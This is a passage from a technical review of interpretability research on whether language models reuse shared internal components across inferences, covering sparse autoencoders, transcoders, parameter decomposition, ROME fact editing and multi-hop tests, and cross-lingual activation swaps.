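| Dictionary entry chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Counting words in the text | 0.914 | not tested |

Choosing the entry with labelled examples greatly improved detection, so inaccurate labels explain much of the poor result. The improvement is less impressive compared with the score for counting words, which uses no information from inside the model. The entries that were better at detection were no better at steering. An entry may reliably indicate a concept without being a good way to make the model express it, just as a probe can detect information that doesn't affect the model's output.

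Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a second negative result, also in 2025. According to the summary by Feldhus and Kopf (2025) in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, sparse autoencoders did worse than linear probes. Neither result settles whether a dictionary entry is a common factor. Makelov and colleagues found that a learned direction can control an answer through a pathway the network does not normally use, so the method that steers best may not be the one that finds the network's own components.

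Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that AxBench underestimated the dictionaries. When they selected and labelled entries with a supervised procedure, steering came close to the benchmark's score for LoRA. This suggests that the dictionaries contained better entries than the ones researchers had found using the original labels. But a supervised procedure needs examples of the concept, so using one gives up part of the advantage of not having to know what to look for.

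Other defenders think AxBench tested the wrong use. The title of a 2025 paper by Peng and colleagues, cited in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026), states their position: *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. This is a reasonable approach to studying common factors. A researcher can use a dictionary to find a possible component for, say, unmarried men, and then use interventions that do not depend on the dictionary to test whether the model has it.

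Newer designs try to reduce splitting and absorption. A Matryoshka autoencoder trains nested dictionaries together, so a small group of entries has to reconstruct the activations on its own, and so does each larger group containing it. This should discourage absorption, because a small group with no entry for "short" still needs the entry for "starts with S" to fire on that word. *HiPACE* (2026) notes that such variants did best at moderate sparsity on SAEBench, a collection of tests for dictionaries. It also proposes evaluating a general concept together with its more specific ones, since scoring entries one at a time can miss how a dictionary has divided the general concept among them. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled entries from many runs and built new dictionaries from the ones that recurred most often. After brief further training, these reconstructed the activations almost as well as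 ordinary dictionaries.

### From states to steps: transcoders and attribution graphs

These dictionaries all describe activations at one point in the network, but a transcoder describes a step between two points. It has the same encoder, sparsity rule and decoder, except that its encoder reads the input of an MLP layer and its decoder is trained to produce that layer's output. For example, one entry might read "bachelor" and write "unmarried". If that entry were active for every bachelor, it would be a candidate for a shared processor, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder can't provide. A cross-layer transcoder lets one entry write to several layers.

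Researchers link these entries into attribution graphs, which show the active entries and the estimated influence of each on later entries and on the output. A graph for "Oscar is a bachelor" might have an arrow from a bachelor entry to an entry for being unmarried. Each graph covers only one input, so a researcher has to compare graphs for sentences about many men to see whether their paths pass through the same entry. The paths could look separate because the dictionary split one concept into several entries, or shared because it merged several concepts into one.

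Bushnaq and colleagues point out that an attribution graph is not a full explanation, because one cannot calculate the model's output from the graph alone. The estimates of influence can also be wrong, because they usually come from gradients, which measure the effect of a tiny change. If an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one word, a tiny change hardly affects it, but deleting the input might affect it greatly.

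A more basic worry is that a transcoder, which differs in form from the part of the network it replaces and is usually much wider, may reach the same output in a different way. Bushnaq and colleagues tested this by replacing all four MLP layers of a small language model at once. They trained one set of transcoders to preserve the model's predictions when each received the original model's activations. In that condition, the prediction error rose by as little as 0.18, but it rose by about 3 when each transcoder received activations already altered by the earlier replacements. Transcoders trained in the second condition failed similarly in the first. Faithful copies of the MLP layers should have done about equally well in both, so these transcoders had apparently learned to compensate for one another's errors. However, they were trained on the model's final predictions, whereas transcoders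 are usually trained to match each layer separately.

### Splitting the weights themselves

Parameter decomposition divides up the network's own weights instead of replacing parts of the network. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) require that the components add up to the original weights, that as few as possible be needed for any one input, and that each be as simple as possible. Their example is the knowledge that the sky is blue, which may involve neurons in several layers but could still be one component. Removing that component should change the output only when the model uses the fact. The method recovered the known mechanisms of three toy networks, but it needed a great deal of computation because every component was as large as the whole network.

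Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, reduced the cost by splitting each weight matrix into rank-one pieces. A rank-one piece reads activity along one direction and writes along another. Suppose a matrix has the rows (3, 1) and (0, 2). It is the sum of two pieces:

- The first reads along (1, 1), which stands for "bachelor", and writes (2, 1), which stands for "unmarried". Its rows are (2, 2) and (1, 1).
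- The second reads along (1, −1), which stands for "pilot", and writes (1, −1), which stands for "can fly". Its rows are (1, −1) and (−1, 1).

For a bachelor, (1, 1), the full matrix gives (4, 2), which is twice "unmarried". Removing the first piece changes this output to (0, 0). For a pilot, (1, −1), the matrix gives (2, −2) with or without the first piece. Each weight in the full matrix combines contributions from both pieces, which cancel in the weight of 0. But each piece carries out one step, so such a piece is a candidate for a shared processor.

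To find such pieces in a trained network, the method also trains a function that predicts, on a scale from 0 to 1, how important each piece is for each input. It multiplies each piece by a random number between its predicted importance and 1, so an important piece stays nearly unchanged while an unimportant one may be reduced, even to zero. Training keeps the network's output close to the original under these random reductions and pushes the importance values down.

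The random deletions prevent the method from replacing a general connection with a list of separate cases. Suppose a network has one connection of strength 1 from "bachelor" to "unmarried". A false decomposition could give each of a hundred men his own copy of the connection, also of strength 1, and add a leftover piece of −99 so that the total is still 1. Each man then gets the right output when only his own copy is switched on. But all the copies respond to "bachelor", including the ninety-nine that are supposedly irrelevant to Adam. If they were irrelevant, switching them on at half strength alongside his copy would be harmless. Instead, with the leftover piece still off, this raises the total from 1 to 50.5. Bushnaq and colleagues (2026) make a general version of this argument, in which the false decomposition amounts to a lookup table of the training data.

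Their 2026 method adds a search for the combination of deletions that does the most damage, since random ones may miss it. It also addresses the opposite mistake, which is to combine connections that should be separate. In a real list, a hundred name units might each have their own connection to the same output, "unmarried". Because these connections all write to one place, they can be combined into a single rank-one piece. A penalty that only counts the pieces needed for each input is the same for the combined piece as for a hundred separate ones, since each input needs one piece either way. The new method keeps that penalty and adds a second one for each use of a piece, proportional to log₂(1 + n), where n is the number of times the piece is important in a batch. If a batch mentions each man once, log₂(1 + n) is log₂(101), or about 6.7, for the combined piece and log₂(2) = 1 for each separate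 one, so the combined piece has a higher total penalty. The method should then divide the list correctly, while the ban on harmful combinations of deletions stops it from dividing a connection that really is shared.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. On average, the model needed 205 pieces for each token, about 2 per cent of those in use. When they varied the number of available pieces from half to four times the original, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder entries grew roughly in line with the size of the dictionary. For per-layer transcoders, 57 per cent of the components in a smaller decomposition had more than one close match in a larger one, compared with 2.7 per cent for the pieces of weights. This is good evidence that the new method largely avoids splitting.

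It also found that several attention heads in one layer, though built as separate parts of the model, share a process for looking back at recent tokens. Deleting a single piece of the weights that control what the heads look for greatly reduced this behavior in all of them, while deleting other pieces had little effect. A researcher who studied one head at a time would have counted this shared cause as several.

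In another test, the researchers edited a component that was active when the model was about to complete an emoticon so that it favoured the letter "o", and the model's completions changed as intended. A predictable change is stronger evidence than a loss of ability, but they had chosen this example because few components seemed to be involved. LoRA fine-tuning on 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects.

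The decomposition is still far from exact. After 20 steps of searching for harmful deletions among supposedly unimportant pieces, the model's predictions shifted by 0.83, on a scale where 0 means no change. After 320 steps the shift was 40, so some combinations of these pieces matter a great deal. Some pieces also appeared to serve two unrelated computations, depending on whether the activity they read was positive or negative, which could make separate causes look shared despite the new penalty. The pieces also varied between seeds. For the directions that pieces read and write, the best matches had an average similarity of about 0.5, compared with 0.8 for per-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that a network may have many equally faithful decompositions. If so, a shared piece is better established when it reappears in several of them.

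Later work in 2026 reduces the computation the approach needs and ties it more closely to activations. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) describes each piece by the direction it reads, the direction it writes and the contexts in which it takes part. The contexts matter for common factors because two pieces with similar directions might serve different groups of inputs, like separate gates for different men. Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, decompose only the weights needed for chosen inputs and leave the rest as one large remainder. They extracted the part of a four-block model that handles CSS, a language for styling web pages, with about 7 per cent of the computation the full decomposition had required. In a twelve-block model, they deleted and rewired memorised sequences with negligible effects on other inputs.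 A researcher could target sentences about bachelors in the same way, but would also need sentences that draw other conclusions about the same men to learn whether any piece serves more than the step to "unmarried".

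## Changing a stored fact and checking what follows from it

Suppose a language model answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that people near it speak French, and that the river beside it is the Seine. If one component supplies the tower's location for all three answers, changing that location to Rome should also change the other two answers to "Italian" and "the Tiber". Researchers usually edit facts to correct or update a model, but the same edits can test for a common factor.

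### Locating and rewriting a fact

The best-known early method comes from Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They first looked for the fact with causal tracing, a form of activation patching that runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record its activations.
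2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle", which makes "Seattle" less likely.
3. They repeat the corrupted run but restore one activation to its clean value. The more likely "Seattle" becomes, the more that activation matters.

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 2019 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Restoring a single state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered an average of 8.7 points.

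That state might only give later layers the identity of the landmark in the sentence. To check this, Meng and colleagues kept the same token's MLP outputs at their corrupted values. Restoring states in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, so the middle MLP layers must do something necessary to get from the name to the answer. They proposed that these layers retrieve facts about the subject, which attention later copies to the end of the sentence.

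They then treated the second weight matrix of one MLP, W, as a store of keys and values. The key k is the pattern of hidden activations at the last token of the subject's name, and the value is the output Wk. To move the Eiffel Tower to Rome, their method (Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME) uses gradient descent to find a new value v that makes the model answer "Rome". It then changes the matrix so that k produces v. In its simplest form, the change is

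W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The new output differs from the old one by v − Wk, and the factor kᵀ means that the layer adds more of this difference the more its input resembles k. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes the change as one column of numbers multiplied by one row, like the rank-one pieces in the previous section.

For example, let "Paris" be (1, 0) and "Rome" be (0, 1). The key for the Eiffel Tower is (1, 0), the key for the Louvre is (0.6, 0.8), and W has the rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 0), so both keys produce "Paris". The edit changes the rows to (0, 0.5) and (1, 0). The tower's key now produces "Rome", but the Louvre's produces (0.4, 0.6), which is closer to "Rome" than to "Paris". The full method reduces such side effects by replacing kᵀ with a direction that has smaller dot products with the keys the layer usually receives. Here (1, −0.75) would work, because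 its dot product is 1 with the tower's key and 0 with the Louvre's.

### What carried over to paraphrases

Meng and colleagues tested ROME on false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". After an edit, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 96.4 per cent of paraphrased prompts in GPT-2 XL and 99.1 per cent in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. After the Curie edit, GPT-2 XL completed "My favorite scientist is Pierre Curie, who" with a claim that he invented the first vaccine. It still described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as working in astronomy.

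The effect was weaker on paraphrases than these percentages suggest. In GPT-2 XL, the new answer's probability exceeded the old one's by an average of 98 percentage points on the original wording and 63 on paraphrases. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) note in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* that the paraphrases also kept the subject's exact name. The edited layer therefore received a similar key each time.

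The similarity depends on the layer. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions*, compared GPT-J's keys for original and rephrased prompts. The average cosine similarity between them (the dot product after scaling both to length 1) fell from about 0.80 in layer 5 to 0.50 in layer 25. In the simple formula, a rephrased key of the same length would receive about 80 per cent of the change in layer 5 and half in layer 25. Accuracy on rephrased questions also fell, from 92.5 per cent after edits to layer 5 to 31.7 per cent after edits to layer 20.

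Budding takes Meng and colleagues' results as preliminary evidence of a causal common factor, because ROME's edits changed most answers about the edited fact and relatively few other answers. She suggests that the scores may be imperfect because the edits missed a common factor, or because factors overlap in a distributed network. She also warns that a fact may span several layers.

The results suggest that later layers process the tower's state in much the same way for different wordings, because a value fitted to one wording also works for others. They are weaker evidence about what caused the original answers, because an edit reveals a common factor only if it changes something that was already producing those answers. For example, Davies's imaginary reader List has a separate entry for each of 125 strings. If we added a device to List that replaced the first sound with p whenever a string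 began with b, this one change would alter 25 pronunciations in the same way, even though List has no rule for b.

### Where a fact is and where an edit works

Causal tracing finds important states in the unedited model, which seemed to show that ROME meets this condition. Hase and colleagues tested whether tracing results predicted editing success for 652 facts that GPT-J knew. Tracing placed many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, the layers that editing methods usually change, yet edits to those layers still worked. In layer 6, facts with stronger tracing effects were slightly harder to edit (correlation −0.13), and in most other layers the correlation was close to zero.

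The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8 per cent. Edits scored above 96 per cent on average in every layer tested except the last, which left few failures for tracing to predict. But tracing also predicted success poorly with other editing methods and other measures of success. It did little better when Hase and colleagues erased facts, the simplest form of unlearning, by training the model to make the right answer less likely. Across all their methods and tasks, tracing explained at most 3.2 per cent of the variation beyond what the choice of layer explained.

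Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in other layers. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) found a similar problem with truthfulness. Optimised changes to 16 randomly chosen attention heads were often as effective at steering a model's answers as changes to the heads where researchers had located the concept. An edit can therefore succeed in a place that did not produce the original answer, which removes much of the support for Budding's reading.

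### What did not follow from the new fact

Editing a common factor for a fact's wider use should change the conclusions that depend on the fact, as well as paraphrases of it. *MQuAKE* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, 2023) tested this with multi-hop questions, which chain two to four facts. For example, if an edit makes Rishi Sunak the British prime minister instead of Boris Johnson, the answer to "Who is married to the British Prime Minister?" should also change.

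Before any edits, GPT-J answered 40.5 per cent of these questions correctly, although it could recall each fact separately. After ROME edits, it recalled 88.3 per cent of the new facts but answered only 7.4 per cent of the multi-hop questions. Missing facts explain little of this drop, because the edited model could recall every fact in the chain in 84.6 per cent of cases. Writing out the intermediate steps raised its accuracy to 19.9 per cent, half its accuracy with the same method before the edits. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) reports a similar gap for ROME in GPT-2 XL, with accuracy of 61.5 per cent on single facts and 12.5 per cent on multi-hop questions.

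Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, tested a wider range of consequences. They counted only successful edits and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand. Edits carried over to other names for the subject with at least 86.8 per cent accuracy in every setting. Accuracy was much lower for most other consequences, as these averages for ROME on GPT-2 XL show. The examples assume an edit that gives the musician Prince a new sibling.

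| What the edited model should get right | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The profession of Prince's sibling | 37.9% |
| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records, who is Prince | 37.7% |
| Logical consequences, such as Prince being the new sibling's sibling | 26.5% |
| Unrelated facts about Prince, such as who his mother is | 37.6% |

The low score for unrelated facts suggests a weakness in the method. The model reads "Prince" before the rest of the question, so the layer receives the same key whether the question is about his sibling or his mother. Replacing the value for that key can therefore disturb everything the layer contributes about him. When Cohen and colleagues put the new fact in the prompt instead of editing the weights, average accuracy was more than 10 points higher than with ROME for one model and 29 points higher for another. This shows that those models could draw many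 of the inferences when given the fact as text.

Reversed questions fail for a simpler reason, which is that a question starting from Seattle produces a different key from one starting from the Space Needle. Meng and colleagues found that changing "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" does not change "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle", so one has to edit both. In Davies's terms, the two directions are also different patterns, so each could have its own common factor.

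Multi-hop scores also mix two kinds of question. In some, the new fact supplies an intermediate step. In others, it supplies the last step, so the inserted word is the right answer and a model can score well simply by favouring that word. *Robust Knowledge Editing via Explicit Reasoning Chains for Distractor-Resilient Multi-Hop QA* (2025) found that the answer matched an inserted word in 1,852 cases in the 3,000-question version of MQuAKE.

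Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, tested the two kinds of question separately in three newer models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the models scored 81 to 89 per cent when the inserted word was the answer, but about 30 per cent when it was only an intermediate step. With the original facts, they scored 51 to 54 per cent on the same chains. Adding practice questions that used the new facts in reasoning hardly helped.

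### Copies, damage and overrides

One explanation is that the model stores a fact in several copies, and the edit changes only some of them. A transformer may need several copies because its layers run in order. To answer a two-step question without writing out the first step, the model has to identify the intermediate person or place before it can recall a fact about them. By then, the early layers have already run at that token, so the second fact may have to be available in later layers too.

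The results of He and colleagues fit this account. In GPT-J, early edits worked better for the first step and late edits for the second. They also wrote the same fact into six layers at once:

| Layers edited | Accuracy when the new fact is the first step | Accuracy when it is the second step | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 28.3% | 3.9% | 76.3% |
| 20 | 3.3% | 10.0% | 65.6% |
| 5, 8, 11, 15, 17 and 20 | 23.3% | 39.8% | 17.0% |

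He and colleagues emphasise that average accuracy on two-step questions rose from 16.1 to 31.6 per cent. But the whole gain came from questions where the inserted word was the answer. Specificity, the share of prompts about similar subjects on which the model still prefers the old, correct answer, fell sharply. Some of the gain may therefore come from the model producing the inserted word too readily.

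Shi's results for AlphaEdit, a newer relative of ROME that writes into early MLP layers, are better evidence for copies. AlphaEdit scored 30 to 58 per cent when it had changed the first step, whose subject the question names, but only 6 to 12 per cent when it had changed the second, whose subject the model has to work out. General damage is an unlikely explanation, because AlphaEdit left nearly all other facts intact.

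Damage probably matters more for ROME. Cohen and colleagues classified 200 failures in each of three models. The edited models gave the old answer in only 20.5 to 27 per cent of them, whereas the unedited models should have given it much more often. In another 31 to 45 per cent, the edited models gave a non-answer such as "unknown", and in the rest they gave a wrong answer or unrelated text. Some of the wrong answers could have been the inserted word rather than a sign of damage.

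An override would instead leave the original fact in place and add a stronger signal further along the path to the answer. He and colleagues found that after an edit, the old answer was still among the ten most likely tokens in 46 per cent of cases. An override could explain this, but so could surviving copies of the original fact.

Shi tested fine-tuned models more directly. In a question about the head of state of someone's country, the phrase for the country should produce an internal state that represents the new country, say Japan. In one model, this internal state was still closer to the old country in 62 per cent of questions. Shi replaced it with the unedited model's internal state on reading "This is about Japan". Accuracy rose from between 21 and 28 per cent to about 55 per cent in that model, and to between 35 and 51 per cent in the other two. Inserting the internal state for the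 old country or an unrelated one gave at most 20 per cent. The second step, from country to head of state, therefore still worked and mainly lacked the right input, which is evidence against damage as the main cause of the errors in these models.

### An experiment to tell them apart

Shi's experiment cannot distinguish copies from an override, because either could leave the old country in the state that the second step uses. Researchers would also need to examine the model before the edit. Suppose an edited model answers that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome but fails to answer "Italian" when asked which language people speak around it. We can run the transfer test from the section on changing activations on the unedited model. We fit a swap of the tower's city using only direct questions, then apply the same swap to the question about language.

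| Test | Separate copies | Damage to a shared factor | Override after a shared factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap Paris for Rome in the unedited model | The city changes, but the language stays French | Both change | Both change |
| Inspect the same state after the edit | It represents Rome | It represents Rome poorly or has lost other information | It still represents Paris |
| Put a clean Rome state there in the edited model | The language does not become Italian | It becomes Italian | It becomes Italian |

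The swap has to pass the earlier checks for artificial pathways, and researchers should repeat the tests for each consequence, since the answers about the language and the river could be wrong for different reasons. If the swap fails to transfer, fitting a new one on the language question could locate a second copy. Editing both copies should then correct both answers without making "Rome" more likely elsewhere. If the later steps are also damaged, even a clean Rome state will not restore "Italian".

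Removing part of an edit can also show how the new information reaches the answer. *ACE* (2025) describes a method that changes both an early and a late part of a chain of facts. Masking the late change left the activations for the intermediate step stable, while the activation at the final answer fell by more than 40 per cent. The new information therefore seems to have passed through the intermediate step instead of entering only at the end.

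Shi also found that facts a model learned in its original training can support direct answers without being fully available for inference. Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered 75 per cent of two-step questions for which it had already learned both facts. Shi then retrained it on the first fact while pulling its internal state for the intermediate person or place towards the state it has when processing that name. Accuracy rose to 89 per cent, although the retraining added no new information. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same sentences instead lowered accuracy to 57 per cent.

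## What experiments have found about reuse across inferences

Researchers can also use two-step questions to look for shared states in an unedited model. To complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could first work out "Texas" and then recall its capital, or it could use a learned direct link from Dallas to Austin. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found both routes in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their attribution graph had one path that ran through a group of Texas features and another that skipped them. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

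The swap shows that the model's representation of Texas helps cause the answer, despite the direct route, but not how the model gets from a state to its capital. The swap would have the same effect if the model used fifty separate links, one for each state. Capitals follow no rule, so the model has to store something separate for each one. The graph covers only one question. To find out whether the same representation of Texas is also used for questions about its governor or largest city, researchers need a direction that represents Texas in all of these questions.

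### Reading a state as words

Gurnee and colleagues, also at Anthropic, proposed a way to find such directions in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Their Jacobian lens gives each word in a model's vocabulary a direction in every layer. A Jacobian is a table of derivatives. Here it records how much each coordinate of the final layer's state would change if we slightly changed each coordinate of an earlier state. This effect depends on the surrounding text, so the lens averages the table over many texts. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, write the average for layer ℓ as

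J = average over x and p of Σ ∂h(L, p′) / ∂h(ℓ, p)

where h(ℓ, p) is the state in layer ℓ at position p of text x, and L is the last layer. The sum runs over position p′ = p and all later positions, because a state can affect words that the model produces much later. To read a state h as words, we multiply it by J and score the result as if it came from the last layer. If the model's output vector for a word is u, the word's score, leaving out a rescaling step, is

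u · Jh = (Jᵀu) · h

so Jᵀu is the word's direction in that layer.

Suppose a model with two-dimensional states has the output vector (1, 0) for "violin" and (0, 1) for "bachelor". In half of all texts the table has the rows (0.4, 1) and (1, 0), and in the other half the first row is (−0.4, 1) instead. The state (2, 0) always raises the score for "bachelor" by 2, but it raises the score for "violin" by 0.8 in half of the texts and lowers it by 0.8 in the others. The effects on "violin" cancel in the average table, so the lens reads the state as "bachelor".

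Averaging makes the lens useful in a search for common factors because it keeps the effects a state has across many contexts. The lens can also miss things. *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, which Anthropic invited from an outside researcher, points out that many models split numbers into single digits. Such a model may have a direction for twenty-two, but the lens would have no single word for it.

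The reviewer reproduced the core results in another model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and finds the experiments on unspoken intermediate steps especially convincing. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", neither the question nor the answer mentions France, yet swapping the direction for France can change the answer. A simpler explanation is that the vector for "Paris" is roughly the sum of a general French direction and a direction for capitals, so the model could find both in parallel, without an intermediate step. If so, swapping the answer directly should work about as well as swapping the country. Gurnee and colleagues found that swapping the country worked significantly better in the layers where they expected the intermediate step, but the reviewer found some questions in Qwen for which the two swaps worked about equally well.

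Multi-step arithmetic gave similar evidence. To calculate (3 + 4) × 2, a model needs the intermediate result 7. Gurnee and colleagues found the results of successive steps in successive bands of layers. Directions they obtained by a different method, subtracting average activations, worked in the same bands.

The review describes the lens as a method for finding a model's variables, which tells us little about how the model computes them. The lens can therefore help find states that inferences share, but it cannot show whether they share a processor.

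### One country, several questions

Huang and Wang (2026), in *Probing the "Conscious" Mind*, also used the lens to test one concept in several inferences, this time in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. They showed Qwen3-VL-8B a national flag, asked a question about the country, and replaced part of the model's state with the same part from a run on another flag. For each country, they chose up to 25 of the lens's word directions that together best reconstructed what was distinctive about its state. Canada's included the directions for "Canada", "Canadian" and "maple". Unlike distributed alignment search, their method did not train the swap to change any answers.

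Replacing Ireland with Tunisia changed the model's answer for the capital from Dublin to Tunis and for the currency code from EUR to TND. Four of six answers became correct for Tunisia, but those about the internet domain and the telephone calling code did not. A further test used 51 pairs of countries and seven questions, including one about the country's name. Replacing the larger sets of directions changed most answers to match the new country, though calling codes were again the least reliable. Replacing the model's whole state changed every answer to match, so the state contained the information about calling codes, at least partly outside the chosen directions.

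Exchanging only the directions for the names "Canada" and "Australia" changed which country the model named, but the model still gave the capital as Ottawa. Exchanging 25 directions for each country changed its answer to "Canberra". A word's own direction may therefore matter more for producing the word than for drawing conclusions about what it stands for.

These swaps could also have carried over some of the answer along with the country. Huang and Wang edited every layer of the model's language component and took the replacements from a run in which the model was answering the same question about the other flag. The later layers of that run already contain the answer. Huang and Wang excluded the answer words when choosing directions, but the directions for "Tunisia" and "Tunis" may overlap. A stricter test would take the replacement from a run with a different question, such as one about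 the currency, and check whether the capital the model names still changes.

They also tested whether the model needs these directions, by asking for the capital with a plain grey image in place of the flag. Copying the country's components from the flag run into the grey run, using 35 directions for each country, restored the right answer in about 85 per cent of cases. But when they copied the grey run's components into the flag run, the model usually still answered correctly. The components passed both tests in only 15 per cent of cases. In each of the three model families they studied, larger models depended on the components less.

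The country directions are thus a shared state that several inferences can use, but the model has other ways to reach the same answers. Further evidence comes from 40 questions that require an extra step, such as which province contains the capital. Swapping both the country and the capital worked more often than swapping the country alone. If the country swap were complete and the model always worked out the capital from the country, swapping the capital too would not have helped.

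Different models also arrange their word directions in similar ways. Murphy and Brostow compared 23 language models from five families. In late layers, the similarity between families averaged 0.78, on a scale where unrelated arrangements score about 0 and matching ones score 1. They then used 6,000 words to fit a rotation from one model's directions to another's, and applied it to the directions of words left out of the fit. The rotated directions had 92 per cent of the steering effect on the second model that the best unrestricted linear map achieved. This makes it less likely that the directions are accidents of one training run. But it shows only that the models overlap, and each could still draw its inferences through separate processors.

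### The same grammar in many languages

A multilingual model could learn an inference once for all languages or separately for each. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. In all three graphs, the same entries for smallness and for opposites were active in the middle layers, and other entries then produced a word in the right language. When the researchers replaced the entries for opposites with entries for synonyms, the model gave a synonym in each language. This is good evidence that the model shares states across languages, though only for very few questions.

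Boguraev, Nakai and colleagues ran a much larger test with grammar in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* (2026). In "The man near the cabinet is" and "The men near the cabinet are", the verb depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. They used distributed alignment search to find one direction that switches the verb in one language, then intervened on the same direction in other languages. They repeated this for the gender of pronouns and for sentences with a missing object, such as "I know what she saw". The study covered fifteen languages and four models with between 1 and 3.4 billion parameters, although some languages lack one of the constructions.

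The swaps had a significantly larger effect in other languages than in two controls. In one control, the sentences stayed the same but the possible answers were unrelated words, such as "dog" and "run". In the other, the researchers applied a swap fitted on one construction to a different construction. The effect was also larger than in the controls when the languages used different scripts, so it cannot come only from shared pieces of words.

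Swaps transferred better between languages with similar grammar. In mGPT, the only model tested whose training data is openly available, the amount of text in a language did not consistently predict how well its swaps transferred. Transfer was better both to and from languages that resembled many of the others, but these correlations are based on only 7 to 13 languages.

Partial transfer can occur even if each language has its own component for reading grammatical number. Suppose English marks the difference between singular and plural along (1, 0), Italian marks it along (0.8, 0.6), and each language's reader uses that language's direction. A swap along the English direction changes an Italian state by (0.8, 0), which changes the Italian reader's output by 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. A swap along the Italian direction would change it by 1, so the transfer would be 64 per cent even though the languages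 share no reader and their directions only overlap. Boguraev and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the complete mechanism.

Overfitting is another concern, because the same search method gave unstable results on unfamiliar sentences in Kumon and Yanaka's study. Boguraev and colleagues therefore repeated two of their three experiments with new answer words. The swaps still generally carried over better than the controls, which is evidence that the researchers had not merely found translations of particular words.

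### Shared heads and new nouns

Kumon and Yanaka came closer to finding a shared processor by patching individual attention heads. They studied seven English constructions in which a word or phrase fills a gap later in the sentence, as "who" does in "The man knows who the teacher liked". In Pythia 1B, the same three heads, two in one layer and one two layers later, carried information from that word or phrase to the end of the sentence in all seven. A control task, which asked which country a capital belongs to, depended on a different pattern of components.

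They then multiplied the outputs of the three heads by up to 1.5 and tested the model on BLiMP, a collection of paired grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Accuracy on sentences with gaps rose or stayed the same, including for kinds of gap they had not used to find the heads. It also rose for some other kinds of sentence, such as those with another phrase between the subject and the verb. The heads therefore probably help the model follow sentence structure in general. On Budding's account, this would disqualify them as a common factor for sentences with gaps, because they take part in other transitions too, but we would expect a reusable processor to do this.

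Earlier versions of Pythia show that the model took longer to learn a rarer construction but eventually used these same heads for it. Embedded questions, like the one about the teacher, are about fifteen times as common in English as pseudo-clefts, which begin like "Who the dancer is listening to is". The patching results for embedded questions were close to their final values after 4,000 training steps, while those for pseudo-clefts were still below theirs after 10,000.

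Kumon and Yanaka found no shared mechanism for negative polarity items, which are words like "any" and "ever" that can appear only in certain contexts. We can say "No student has ever liked it" but not "The student has ever liked it". Questions, conditionals and superlatives also allow these words. They tested eight kinds of context, and the components that mattered differed between them. After "no", for example, some of the information reached the end of the sentence in earlier layers.

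The negative polarity result resembles a list only at the level of whole constructions, because within each kind of context a single mechanism could still handle every noun and verb. There may also be no single rule for the model to learn. Some linguists have tried to explain all the contexts that allow negative polarity items by one logical property, while others distinguish several kinds of item with different requirements.

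A head that handles every sentence might still work with a separate entry for each noun. Studdiford and Misra (2026), in *(V)LMs generalize beyond surface co-occurrence*, tested for this by adding a new singular noun and its plural to two trained models, the 2- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3-VL. They trained only the vectors for these two words. In one condition, the wording of the training sentences showed which noun was plural. In the other, the captions were identical and only the pictures showed whether there was one creature or several.

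In both conditions, the models then chose the right verb form more often than chance, even with three other nouns between the subject and the verb. Before the new nouns existed, the researchers had fitted interventions that switch the verb form. These interventions also worked on the new nouns, with no significant difference between nouns learned from text and nouns learned from pictures.

This result helps with the problem of the hundred gates, where a new bachelor activates the shared state but has no gate to the conclusion. The new nouns could not have had gates of their own either, because training changed only their vectors. The model must therefore get from these nouns to the right verb through a mechanism that already serves other nouns. This is evidence of a shared processor, although the model may have more than one. During training, the new nouns' vectors moved towards those of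 familiar singular or plural nouns, so the new nouns may use a mechanism that serves only nouns with similar vectors.

Both models use the same vector to read a word and to produce it, so training a model to produce the plural noun for a picture of several creatures also changed how it reads that noun. This may have helped with the nouns learned from pictures. In a model with separate vectors, learning to produce a noun might not so easily help the model read it.

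### A format built from examples

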